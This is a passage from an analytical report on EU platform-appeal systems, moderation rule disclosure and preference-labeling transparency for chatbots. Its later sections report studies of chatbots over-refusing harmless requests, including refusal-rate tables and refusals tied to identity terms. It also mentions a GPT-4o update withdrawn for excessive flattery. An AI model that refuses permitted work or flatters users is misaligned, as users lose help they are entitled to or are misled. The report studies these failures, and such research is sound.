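Much of the variation comes from what each body counts as a win. Appeals Centre Europe asks the platform for the disputed content and may decide for the user by default if nothing arrives within 30 days. It made 7,378 default decisions in the year to March 2026, or 72% of the total. Users won 88% of cases if those count as wins, and 59% if they are excluded. Missing content was most common in disputes about account suspensions. The centre had more than 5,000 eligible disputes of this kind but received enough content to decide fewer than 150, and it overturned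 only about a third of those suspensions.

According to Eder and colleagues, User Rights ruled against the platform in 84.4% of concluded cases, and in 72.1% of those where it carried out a substantive legal review. Users win by default when the platform doesn't supply the evidence. That is a serious failing, but it doesn't show that a moderator made a mistake.

Winning an appeal doesn't always get the post restored either. User Rights found that TikTok ended up handling content as it had recommended in close to 90% of cases, compared with about 13% for Meta's platforms. Eder and colleagues work either for User Rights or for Tremau, which sells moderation software, so they have an interest in a larger role for dispute bodies. That interest doesn't easily explain the gap between TikTok and Meta, though, because User Rights measured both.

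Critics also dispute who should pay. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) describes a laboratory game by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec that helped shape the law. Players paid a fee to complain, and if they won, the provider refunded it and paid the dispute body. The provider's decisions became more accurate, which makes sense because correct decisions saved it money.

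In the real system, platforms pay for each dispute regardless of who wins. The law allows the certified bodies to charge users a small fee, but none of the eleven does, because they compete for cases. Sullivan and colleagues argue that this rewards quantity over quality. They draw on their work with an industry partnership whose members pay for these disputes, and a user fee would also deter people with good cases and little money. Their point about incentives is still sound, because a platform saves no money on a dispute by having made the right decision.

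Regulators are still adjusting the appeals system. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, published in November 2026, found that out-of-court settlement works but has problems in five areas, including fees, the exchange of case information and the implementation of decisions. On November 30 the Commission legally bound Meta to its promises to improve its internal complaint system and gave it four months to carry them out, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Four days later the Commission asked the public for evidence on how both kinds of appeal are working, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026).

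### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Maynard calls the 39.1% reversal rate the closest thing in the Act's data to a "self-graded error rate", but it is a poor estimate of the overall error rate because people choose which decisions to appeal.

Take a platform that makes 100,000 decisions, of which 2% are wrong. People appeal 10% of the wrong decisions and 0.5% of the right ones, and the reviewers make no mistakes:

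| | Decisions | Appeals | Successful appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 2,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Right | 98,000 | 490 | 0 |
| Total | 100,000 | 690 | 200 |

Users win 200 of 690 appeals, or 29%, although only 2% of the decisions were wrong. In general, if e is the error rate, a the share of wrong decisions that people appeal, and b the share of right ones:

success rate = e·a / (e·a + (1 − e)·b)

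The same 29% could come from a careful platform or a terrible one, depending on how much likelier people are to appeal a wrong decision than a right one:

| Wrong decisions are… | Error rate behind a 29% success rate |
|---|---|
| no likelier to attract an appeal | 29% |
| 5 times likelier | 7.5% |
| 20 times likelier | 2% |
| 100 times likelier | 0.4% |

Differences between companies are just as hard to interpret. In Maynard's figures, the online shop SHEIN reversed 93.5% of the decisions that users complained about, and YouTube reversed 9.6%. SHEIN's sellers may have corrected their listings or sent missing documents before the review. Its high rate is very unlikely to mean that nine out of ten of all its moderation decisions were wrong. YouTube suspended about 1.5 million users for repeatedly making plainly unfounded complaints, so its low rate may partly reflect a large number of such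 complaints. It could also mean that YouTube rarely admits a mistake.

A rising reversal rate can be a sign of improvement. If a clearer complaint form leads people to appeal 20% of the wrong decisions in the example instead of 10%, the reversal rate rises from 29% to 45%. The platform then corrects twice as many mistakes without making any more.

Even then, 1,600 of the 2,000 wrong decisions go uncorrected. To estimate how many decisions are wrong, the platform has to review a random sample of all its decisions. If the true error rate is 2%, the estimate from a sample of 2,000 would usually be within about 0.6 percentage points of it. Appeals still help the people who make them, and many successful appeals about one rule are a good reason to examine that rule.

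Appeals by moderators in Phoenix came closer to measuring how often checkers wrongly recorded an error while the moderators had reason to appeal every mark against them. If all of them had done so, the share of points they got back would have been that rate. Once an expert had to approve each appeal, checkers again saw only a selected group of cases.

### Objecting to the rule itself

Article 21 is less helpful to people who object to a rule itself than to people who think the platform misapplied it. Appeals Centre Europe decides whether the platform followed its own policies, interpreting them with reference to human rights. Under a rule like Facebook's old one on "women drivers", a user who reported an attack could show that the rule was absurd and still lose.

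The Oversight Board can recommend a new rule, and Meta must reply publicly within 60 days. The recommendations are not binding, as Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* notes. *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) says Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025. The Board's annual report describes 74% of its first 317 recommendations as implemented, in progress or work that Meta says it already does, but published evidence showed that Meta had fully implemented only 60.

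Challenging a rule can affect far more people than challenging a single removal, as Meta's rule on the word "shaheed" shows. Meta used to remove posts that used this Arabic word, loosely translated as "martyr", for people on its list of dangerous individuals. The word led to more removals than any other. On the Board's advice, Meta began allowing it where a post shows no signs of violence and doesn't praise those people. The daily number of widely viewed posts containing the word then rose by 19.5%, though news from the Middle East may explain part of that rise.

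### What could someone appeal in preference labeling?

Suppose a chatbot refuses to summarise an employment tribunal's ruling because the ruling quotes a racist slur. The user doesn't know that in similar comparisons months earlier, raters preferred refusals to responses that quoted the slur. Finding and overturning one of the raters' labels would hardly matter, because the reward model learned from thousands of them. Another user may also get a different answer to the same request, because chatbot responses are usually somewhat random.

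European law probably doesn't fill this gap. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, notes that in August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large online search engines. But Articles 20 and 21 of the Act apply to online platforms, and they cover decisions about users' content, accounts and reports, not disappointing answers from a chatbot.

People could appeal some decisions by AI companies in the ordinary way. If a developer closes a user's account for breaking its rules, there is a named person, a date and a decision to reverse. When someone objects to a model's answer, the most useful thing to challenge is the sentence in the guideline that led raters to prefer such answers. In this case, that would be step 1 of the checklist, which made any response with a slur lose the comparison.

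### Tracing complaints to a clause

Developers already collect complaints through thumbs-down buttons and report forms. To use one as a challenge to the guideline, they would need to connect the bad answer with the labels behind it:

1. Group similar reports and check whether the current chatbot still gives the bad answer.
2. Compare the reward model's scores for that answer and a better one. If the better answer already scores higher, the cause probably lies elsewhere, perhaps in a separate safety filter.
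3. Find similar comparisons in the reward data, and the guideline clause that raters applied to them.
4. Correct the clause, have raters judge those comparisons again, and retrain the reward model to see whether the scores change.

Retraining is the strongest test, because a similar comparison in the data may not have affected the answer. It is also the most expensive step, so a developer would reserve it for complaints that recur. The search in step 3 depends on records that include a version number and the rater's reason. Without these, the developer may find the labels but not know which sentence in the guidelines led to them.

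Complaints have the same selection problem as appeals. Users may complain about a refusal but not about flattery or a comforting falsehood. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the chatbot excessively flattering. It later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed. A complaint is a good reason to investigate an answer, but counting complaints as votes can teach the chatbot to please people even when doing so harms them.

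### Panels and public consultation

A review panel can find problems that users don't report. Disabled people might review answers about disability, and Tamil speakers might review answers in Tamil. The developer should give them a random sample of conversations, with users' permission and with identifying details removed, along with the relevant guideline clauses. If a fault affects 2% of answers, a sample of 300 is almost certain to include an example. If it affects 0.1%, the chance is only 26%, so panels also need to see complaints.

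Panel members won't always agree. Some gay people may welcome a joke that others find demeaning, and a panel of eight can't speak for everyone. The panel's powers also need to be clear from the start. In Coyne's terms, an advisory panel supplies evidence about a community's views, and a panel has authority only if the company has promised to act on its decisions.

Public consultation is a way to review the rules rather than individual answers. For its collective alignment project, described in August 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people to rank possible responses to contested requests and explain their choices. It compared the results with its Model Spec and found broad agreement. Where the two differed, it considered changes to the Spec, then adopted some and put off or rejected others.

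This let people outside the company influence general rules before a particular answer harmed anyone. But OpenAI chose the participants and the questions, and decided which disagreements should lead to a change. A sample of a thousand people can show what is broadly popular, but it may include only a few of the people a rule affects most. For example, a rule about wheelchair users could satisfy 95% of the sample and still be wrong in a way that most wheelchair users would notice.

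A later rewrite, like the one in October 2026, can also undo changes that came out of a consultation. Anyone who won a change in 2025 would need a record of it to check whether it is still in place.

### Are these appeals?

A sceptic could fairly call all of this feedback rather than an appeals process. Someone who appeals can expect a decision on their own case, preferably from a person who didn't make the original decision, and a remedy if they win. A user who presses thumbs-down usually gets none of these. Calling the button an appeal would let a developer claim to offer a safeguard that users don't have.

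Preference labeling has no equivalent of a platform's appeal button. But platform appeals often fall short too, and some users win a ruling against Meta and see nothing change. Restoring a single post is the right remedy when a moderator has misapplied a rule to it. When a faulty clause has shaped thousands of labels, the remedy is to change the clause and retrain the model, whether or not the person who complained ever learns of it.

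A developer could still add some of the missing parts of an appeals process. It could let users and organisations challenge a published clause, assign the challenge to someone who didn't write it, and publish a reasoned answer within 60 days, as Meta must do for the Oversight Board's recommendations. If the challenge succeeds, the developer could retrain the model, run the original request again and send the user the new answer. The new answer would come too late for someone who had already acted on bad medical advice. The developer would also have to publish enough of its guideline for people to know which clause to challenge.

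## Publishing the rules and how they are enforced

People can't challenge a rule they have never seen. For years, most of what outsiders knew about Facebook's internal manual came from leaks, including one to Gawker in 2012 and one to the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung in 2016.

### Facebook's manual becomes public

In May 2017 The Guardian reported on more than 100 leaked Facebook training manuals, spreadsheets and flowcharts. Facebook had said publicly that it removed credible threats, and the slides contained its working definition of "credible". Moderators had to delete "someone shoot Trump", because heads of state were a protected category, but could leave up advice on how to snap a woman's neck.

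Monika Bickert, who ran the policy team, replied that Facebook kept some of its methods private to discourage people from finding "workarounds" (Segarra, 2017, *‘We Get Things Wrong’*). Tarleton Gillespie, who studies how platforms govern speech, took the opposite view in a commentary for the research institute Data & Society. He disliked several of the rules but conceded that no detailed guidelines for such ugly material could look good. He was more troubled that the public had needed a leak to see them. A small team in one company had decided what counted as harmful, racist or artistic, and nobody outside could react.

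Facebook published its internal enforcement guidelines in April 2018. Later that year, an employee who thought the company had too much power and too little oversight gave The New York Times more than 1,400 pages from its rulebooks. The newspaper found gaps, biases and plain errors, according to the Benton Institute's summary, *Inside Facebook’s Secret Rulebook for Global Political Speech*. In one case, Facebook had told moderators to remove fundraising appeals for victims of an Indonesian volcano because a co-sponsor was on its internal list of banned groups.

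Facebook replied the next day that its policies were public. It also disputed a claim that a paperwork error had let Ma Ba Tha, an extremist group in Myanmar, stay on the site. Facebook had designated the group a hate organisation in April 2018, six months before the newspaper first contacted the company. But Facebook acknowledged that "one outdated training deck" was still in circulation. The company had started publishing minutes of its policy meetings in November and promised a change log for early 2019. Meta's website now shows dated earlier versions of each standard.

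Facebook's reply and the newspaper's findings can both be true. The company had published its guidelines, but moderators also learned the rules from slides, and an outdated slide doesn't show up in a published guideline or its change log. Vice's investigation, published four months after the guidelines came out in April, found details that appeared only in the internal version. An AI developer would repeat this mistake if it published its labeling guideline but left out the training slides and chat-room rulings.

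### What European law makes platforms publish

The EU's Digital Services Act, which gives users the rights of appeal described in the previous section, also obliges platforms to publish information about enforcement:

- **Statements of reasons.** A platform that removes or restricts a post has to tell the user which law or company rule it applied, what facts it relied on, whether software was involved and how to challenge the decision.
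- **Transparency reports.** Platforms publish counts of their decisions and complaints, and estimates of how often their automated tools err. The largest must also break down their moderation staff by EU language.
- **A public database.** Online platforms send their statements of reasons, without personal data, to a database run by the European Commission. The smallest companies are exempt.

This goes well beyond what Facebook offered in 2018, but the early data had serious faults. In *The DSA's Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci examined all 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms filed in the database's first 100 days, and compared them with the platforms' own transparency reports. A considerable share of the records were inconsistent, and X's were the worst. The platforms used only part of the database's structure, and some of its categories didn't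 fit what they had to report.

Those records date from late 2023, and some of the faults may no longer exist. Since July 2025, platforms have had to use a common template to collect figures for their reports, which should at least make companies easier to compare.

Even with a better template, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the decisions were right, because the database doesn't contain the posts. If a moderator wrongly removes a news report as hate speech, the entry looks the same as one for a correct removal. When a platform leaves up a post that breaks its rules, it files no statement. Outsiders can therefore use the database to learn what platforms say they do and to find contradictions in their accounts, but they can't calculate an error rate from it.

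Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, by contrast, contains the conversations and the raters' choices but not their reasons. Buyl and colleagues could still use it to estimate which principles raters put first, because they could read the responses. A proper check requires the item, the decision, the reason and the version of the rule then in force, and neither kind of record includes all four.

No comparable European database covers preference labels. The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* calls this the best current chance to glimpse what goes into models such as Gemini and Claude, despite significant shortcomings in the official template. But a developer can summarise where its data came from without publishing the instructions it gave its raters.

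### What AI developers disclose

*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) examined the public documentation of six model families from five companies for answers to ten questions. The questions included who chose the aims of training, what happens when those aims conflict, how the company selected its raters and whether it published their labels.

| Models | Fullest account of preference labeling | What later documents add |
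|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT | The complete guideline, the screening process and the demographics of about 40 contractors (2022) | A mention of further comparisons for GPT-4, with nothing about who made them |
| Anthropic's Claude | Excerpts and screenshots of the instructions, rater demographics and about 160,000 published comparisons (2022) | A statement that several data-work platforms supply raters |
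| Meta's Llama | About 1.4 million comparisons, with separate labels for helpfulness and safety and four degrees of preference (2023) | An editing step for Llama 3, and only vague remarks for Llama 4 |
| Google's Gemini | A description of raters comparing responses and a general commitment to good practice with data workers | No guideline or number of labels |
| Google's Gemma | A sentence saying that Google collected pairs of preferences | Almost nothing |
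| Alibaba's Qwen | Six labeling criteria with a short paragraph on each (Qwen 2.5) | Nothing on who the raters are or which criterion wins |

Only OpenAI ever released its full guideline. Chalkidis graded each answer from 0 (no information) to 4 (complete), and only GPT, Claude and Llama earned high marks, all for early projects. He suggests several reasons besides commercial secrecy why later projects scored lower: developers now write more about reasoning and new abilities, they may have had nothing new to report about labeling, and AI-generated feedback has replaced much of the human feedback.

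The last explanation is plausible but hard to check. Chalkidis notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 documents don't explain whether or how the companies use human preference data. 404 Media was still reporting on OpenAI's "AI trainers" in September 2026, so the omission doesn't mean that the human work had ended.

Even a few pages of published method let outsiders examine how a company chose its raters. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, explains that the researchers compared applicants' answers with their own and asked which topics or cultural groups applicants felt comfortable judging, so that the team would cover a broad range. Critics can therefore object that people may overestimate how well they recognise insults aimed at a group they don't belong to. Coyne's argument that these raters worked as an extension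 of OpenAI also depends on this account.

Chalkidis's survey is a working paper by one researcher, last updated in September 2025. It measures what companies document, and a company that publishes nothing may still train its raters well. His list of OpenAI sources leaves out the Model Spec, so his finding that OpenAI stopped explaining how to rank conflicting aims holds for its technical reports but not for everything it publishes.

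D'Alonzo and colleagues traced how OpenAI's stated reasons for design choices changed from 2017 onwards, and similarly concluded that current disclosures aren't enough to judge how a deployed chatbot treats people with different values. They drew a comparison with survey research, where reputable pollsters publish the wording of a question and explain how they chose their sample. Few AI developers now do either for preference labels.

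### Scores for openness

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is a broader measure that scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Twelve indicators concern how a company acquired its training data, including what instructions it gave the people who produced new data and how it paid them. Four concern model behaviour, such as which behaviours the company permits or prohibits.

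| Company | Data acquisition (of 12) | Model behaviour (of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 12 | 4 |
| AI21 Labs | 11 | 4 |
| Writer | 7 | 2 |
| Google | 4 | 3 |
| Meta | 4 | 3 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 4 |
| Amazon | 2 | 3 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 3 |
| Alibaba | 2 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 3 |
| xAI | 0 | 3 |
| Midjourney | 0 | 1 |
| Mistral | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic and OpenAI are far more open about how their models should behave than about the data used to train them. IBM's perfect score on data suggests that companies have some choice about how much to disclose. Wan and colleagues think IBM's business customers may partly explain its score, because a firm that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks and asks more questions than an ordinary chatbot user.

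A company can earn a point on the index without publishing the information. Wan and colleagues also give credit to a company that says it lacks the information and names the supplier that has it, and usually to one that explains that a contract forbids disclosure. That is reasonable for an index of 100 topics, but a high score doesn't guarantee that a company has published a readable labeling guideline.

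The average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Much of the decline could be due to the harder test, since 55 indicators were new and only nine were unchanged. The drop in cooperation is more informative. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary page, 74% of the companies the team contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, but only 30% did in 2025.

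### A behaviour document is not a labeling guideline

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, the list of principles it uses to train Claude, describe how a chatbot should behave. Raters use a labeling guideline to choose between two imperfect responses. These two kinds of document can overlap. When OpenAI introduced the Spec in May 2024, the company said that it intended researchers and raters to use the document when creating RLHF data, and that parts of it came from documentation already in use. Outsiders still can't tell which parts raters received, or what other material they had.

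The difference matters for a request like the one to summarise a tribunal ruling that quotes a racist slur. A developer might have four texts that bear on it:

| Text | What it could contain |
|---|---|
| Published behaviour document | Be respectful, and don't refuse harmless requests |
| Labeling guideline | If only one response contains a slur, choose the other |
| Training slide | A slur in quotation marks still counts |
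| Gold item | A refusal beats a summary that quotes the slur |

Someone who had read only the behaviour document would expect a summary. Raters who followed the other three would teach the reward model to prefer refusals, and the developer could truthfully say that its published policy was against them. Google's position in 2025 was similar in one respect. GlobalLogic's raters were working under new instructions about repeating slurs, but Google could say that its hate speech policy was unchanged.

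Anthropic's constitution has been closer to a labeling guideline, at least in its original use. In a method called Constitutional AI, a language model compared two responses using a principle from the constitution, so a published sentence could serve as an AI labeler's instruction. Anthropic presented this as a way to make explicit the values that human feedback leaves implicit in a chatbot. But the company has also paid people to choose between responses, and publishing the constitution doesn't show what instructions those people received.

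### Four exposures in 2025

Much of what the public knows about recent rater instructions comes from documents that companies didn't mean to release.

In June 2025 Business Insider found that Scale AI had managed work for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that the 85 documents ran to thousands of pages and included at least seven confidential instruction manuals for Google projects. Outsiders could also edit some of the files, so a stranger could have changed an instruction without any rater noticing, which is a worse risk than a competitor reading it. Scale said it was investigating and had switched off public sharing.

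On July 15 the magazine Inc. reported that Surge AI had left the safety guidelines discussed earlier publicly accessible online. Surge played down the document's importance in the reply that Futurism relayed, but gave readers no current guideline to compare it with.

Eight days later Business Insider described a second Surge file, a spreadsheet of websites for workers fine-tuning Anthropic's Claude. According to beSpacific's *Here's the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic's AI models*, workers could use Bloomberg, Harvard University and the New England Journal of Medicine, but not The New York Times or Reddit. The file stayed in an open Google Drive folder until Business Insider pointed it out, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites*. Anthropic said that it hadn't known about the spreadsheet and that Surge had created it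 without Anthropic's involvement.

If so, a contractor decided which sources its workers could trust when they improved Claude's answers, and the company responsible for Claude never saw the list. A team leader at Cognizant similarly invented a rule about images of choking. A developer therefore has to collect any rules its contractors have written before it can publish them.

Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta's "GenAI: Content Risk Standards" allowed chatbots to engage children in romantic or sensual conversation, and that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the document. A Meta spokesman said the passages were erroneous and inconsistent with company policy, and that Meta had removed them after Reuters asked about them. Meta declined to give Reuters the revised version.

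Meta withdrew a dangerous rule because an outsider asked about it, after the company's own review had approved it. This is strong evidence that outside readers are valuable, although one case can't show how often they would find a problem this serious. Meta kept the new text private, so the public had to take the company's word that it had corrected the rule.

In all four exposures, journalists saw only certain versions of certain documents and couldn't measure how often workers followed them. Careless companies are also more likely to leave files open, so the exposed files may not be typical.

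### Do the reasons for secrecy carry over?

Bickert's worry about workarounds is reasonable for social media. A user can misspell the banned words listed in a manual, or stop at four violations if the limit is five. Publishing a labeling guideline reveals less that users can exploit, because the guideline affects a chatbot only through training. Knowing that raters prefer general explanations of burglary doesn't guarantee that the chatbot will give one. Someone who wants a forbidden answer can also try many phrasings and learn more from the replies than from the guideline.

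Some details should still stay private. An instruction that explains exactly which steps make a description of a poison dangerous is itself dangerous. Gold items should also stay private, because raters could memorise the answers and future AI labelers could learn them from the web. In both cases a developer can publish the rule and withhold the examples.

AI developers have a stronger commercial reason to keep their rules secret than Facebook did. An AI company could save months of revision by copying a rival's well-tested guideline, whereas a rival network gained little from reading Facebook's nudity rules. The AI company would still have to pay for its own labels, which are probably worth more than the text. OpenAI published its 2022 guideline in full, and the company still grew after others built on it. A developer that fears copying could publish each version six months after it takes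 effect. The delay would make it harder for the public to correct current mistakes, so developers should publish urgent safety rules sooner.

Companies also withhold their rules to avoid embarrassment, though they seldom say so. Gillespie was right that detailed rules look worse than lofty principles. A sentence telling raters that one insulting joke is less bad than another will look bad in a headline, even if the judgement is sound. Wan and colleagues also point out that disclosing risks can invite lawsuits. Embarrassment and lawsuits do harm companies, but they arise largely because outsiders might object, and letting outsiders object is much of the reason to publish.

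Protecting workers is a good reason to withhold their names, but not the rules they apply. In 2017 The Guardian reported that a software bug had exposed the identities of Facebook moderators to suspected terrorists whose accounts they had reviewed. Raters face less of this danger because no user can connect a bad answer with a particular person's label. Descriptions of small groups of raters still need care, because a category that makes up 5% of a pool of 40 contains only two people, and adding their country and age could identify both.

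However, most arguments for publishing moderation manuals apply at least as strongly to labeling guidelines, because chatbot users receive nothing like a statement of reasons. Raters would also benefit, since they could cite the published guidelines when an auditor or team leader applied a different rule.

Private disclosure is a partial alternative. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) recommends that companies using RLHF in high-stakes systems report key details to the public, to auditors or to both, and suggests private audits for details open to misuse. An auditor bound by confidentiality can inspect gold items and dangerous examples. But Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly rely on private disclosure, which can't create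 public trust on its own. An auditor is also unlikely to notice every problem that a wheelchair user or a Tamil speaker would see in a rule about them.

### A disclosure list for a labeling project

A developer could publish the following for each model it trains on preference labels:

1. **Guideline text and versions.** Include every version with its dates and the reason for each change, as well as training slides and contractors' own instructions. If AI models made some of the labels, name them and publish their prompts. Note where the text omits dangerous details, and let an auditor see them.
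2. **Rater pool.** State how many people made the labels, how the developer or its contractors recruited and screened them, which languages and subjects they knew, what they earned and how long they had for each task. Explain whether they applied the company's judgement or gave their own. Use broad categories where a narrow one could identify someone.
3. **Agreement by topic.** Report raw and chance-corrected agreement before anyone deletes difficult items, and say how many were deleted afterwards. An overall figure can hide a weak subject. If raters agree on 80% of 9,000 ordinary comparisons and 55% of 1,000 about hateful texts, the total is a respectable 77.5%.
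4. **Escalated questions and rulings.** Give the number of flags, the number of separate questions behind them and the typical wait for an answer. Publish the rulings with their reasons and scope, and list the questions still open when training began.
5. **Known gaps.** Name the languages, subjects and groups of users for which the labels are thin, outdated or unreliable.

The last item is the one a company will be most tempted to fill with generalities. A useful entry is specific enough for a reader to act on:

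> No rater could read Tamil. Only 140 comparisons concerned disability, and no disabled person reviewed them. About 2,000 labels on quoted slurs may still follow version 1, which penalised all quotation. Eleven questions about religious satire had no ruling when training began, so the reward data contains no comparisons that raise them.

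## Testing reward data for moderation's known failures

An auditor who can see the reward data can look for gaps that the developer did not list, and could start with the known failures of content moderation. Platforms removed harmless posts, misread dialects and smaller languages, rushed their moderators and exposed them to distressing material, and wrote political choices into rules that looked neutral.

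Finding one of these patterns in reward data doesn't reveal its cause. Suppose a reward model scores a refusal above a good summary of the tribunal ruling that quotes a racist slur. The guideline may have told raters to penalise every slur, or raters may have ignored a sensible guideline. The reward model may have generalised badly from sound labels. It is also possible that raters never saw a good summary. An auditor can separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time:

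| Suspected cause | What the auditor changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline | The instructions | Raters and response pairs |
| Raters | Who judges, or the conditions they work in | Guideline and response pairs |
| Responses | The answers that raters choose between | Guideline, raters and prompts |
| Reward model | The model that learns from the labels | The labels |

Most of the evidence comes from simpler tests, which can establish that a fault exists without establishing who or what caused it.

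### Harmless requests that chatbots refuse

Meta's reviewers found that 70–80% of the posts they checked from one cross-check queue broke no rule. Figures for over-refusal look much lower. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gives refusal rates for three open-weight models on 100,000 English prompts that real users had sent to chatbots: 2.3% for Beam, 2.7% for Nemotron 3 Ultra and 4.3% for GPT-OSS-120B. Some of these refusals may have been right, because the prompts probably included a few harmful ones.

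The two kinds of percentage aren't comparable, though, because Meta's figure is the share of suspect posts that were harmless, while a refusal rate is a share of all requests. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 requests are harmful, and a chatbot refuses 900 of those and 2% of the harmless ones. It refuses 1,980 harmless requests, so 69% of its refusals are mistakes, even though it answers 98% of harmless requests.

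Refusals are more common on sensitive subjects. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), the Qwen 3.5 models answered only 78–84% of harmless questions that came close to a forbidden subject. Across the models tested, false refusals were most common on hate and discrimination, the subject a user would raise by asking for a summary of a discrimination ruling. They averaged 16.3% there, compared with 13.3% on sensitive history and politics and 3.3% on illegal activities.

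Developers' models differ in how often they refuse harmless biology prompts. *BioTIER* (2026) reports that most of 52 models answered over 98% of such prompts, while several Claude models answered 86–89% and Anthropic's most heavily safeguarded models answered fewer. The prompts that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 wrongly refused clustered near the boundary with dangerous subjects, so these two models were overcautious there but not about biology in general.

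The widest range comes from Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, who tested 21 open-weight models, many of them small or several years old. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look risky and toxic ones for comparison, their results included:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts that led to harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
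| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two rates was −0.03, so refusing more harmless requests didn't go with greater safety. *SSP-Bench* reports a correlation of 0.84 between models' safety scores and their over-refusal. The results may differ because the studies defined safety differently and tested different models. Hasan and Biswas count an answer to a toxic prompt as safe if it contains nothing harmful, even if the model didn't refuse. The *SSP-Bench* result concerns models that refuse more harmful prompts, and a model that refuses those readily will tend to refuse harmless ones too. Qwen-2.5-7B's results at least show that a model can score well on both measures in the same test.

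### Do the refusals come from the labels?

The most direct evidence that reward data can cause over-refusal is an audit of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) chose three older models without extensive safety training. They trained one copy of each on only the dataset's helpfulness labels and another on the full dataset, which includes the harmlessness labels. They then tested the models on safe and unsafe prompts from XSTest.

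| Model | Safe prompts refused, helpfulness labels only | Safe prompts refused, full dataset | Unsafe prompts refused, full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.1% | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1% | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1% | 26.0% | 62.5% |

The researchers also read 4,200 of the responses that raters had preferred as less harmful. Only 11.8% were what a developer would want, such as a refusal with a reason or a helpful explanation of the danger. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed, for example by misunderstanding the question or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, but less so than the alternative shown to the rater.

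Raters are right to prefer a confused apology to a racist rant, but thousands of such choices can teach a model to apologise without saying anything useful. After GPT-2 Large was trained on the full dataset, the word "sorry" appeared in 20% of its outputs, up from 0.1%. The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases like "I'm sorry", so they probably counted some confused apologies as refusals, though neither gives the user an answer.

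This failure has no close equivalent in moderation, because a moderator who sees two bad posts can remove both. It also makes it hard to judge how much the guideline is to blame. Chehbouni and colleagues criticise the vagueness of giving Anthropic's raters no definition of harm, but a perfect definition wouldn't have helped a rater who had to choose between nonsense and abuse. The team didn't collect new labels with a clearer guideline or better responses, so its experiment shows that the reward data caused the refusals but not which part of the process was at fault.

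Refusal rates also varied by the group mentioned. After training on the full dataset, GPT-2 Large refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, compared with 30% for "young" and 20% for "older". Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmlessness half of the data, and "young" and "old" in the helpfulness half, so the model may have learned to treat some groups' names as signs of a harmful prompt.

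To test this, the researchers removed every example whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms. The refusal rate on safe XSTest prompts fell from 33.7% to 23.2% for GPT-2 Large and from 26.0% to 21.4% for OPT, but rose slightly for Pythia, from 16.0% to 17.2%. The identity terms therefore seem to explain some of the over-refusal in GPT-2 Large and OPT, but most of it remained without those examples.

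Later models have a similar fault. Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latinos. An older version, Llama-3-8B, refused to engage with someone who wrote that they loved their people and were proud to be Jewish. Hasan and Biswas don't trace these refusals to Meta's preference labels, and they could have come from another stage of training.

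### Changing only the labels

Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, isolated the labels more cleanly by comparing two ways for an AI model to label the same prompts and response pairs.

In the proposed method, the AI labeler only records facts about the prompt and each response, such as the topic, whether the user wants step-by-step instructions, and whether the response is a refusal. Eight fixed rules turn those facts into a verdict on each response, and the response with the better verdict wins. For example, refusing a request on a harmless topic is an "unjustified refusal", and refusing to give instructions on a sensitive topic is a "justified refusal". In the comparison method, the same AI model reads one-sentence descriptions of the rules and gives each response a verdict directly.

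The two methods picked different winners in 93 of 443 pairs. Lyu and Rahmani then trained a chatbot, Gemma-4-12B, on each set of labels, five times per set. They measured how often it refused 1,319 harmless prompts that resembled unsafe ones:

| Training labels | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 45.2% |
| Direct verdicts | 45.6% |
| Recorded facts and fixed rules | 40.5% |

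The gap of 5.1 percentage points has a 95% interval of 4.7 to 5.5, which covers only the variation between training runs. Refusals of toxic prompts didn't differ detectably. Since the policy was nearly the same in both cases, over-refusal can depend on how a labeler applies a guideline as well as on what the guideline says.

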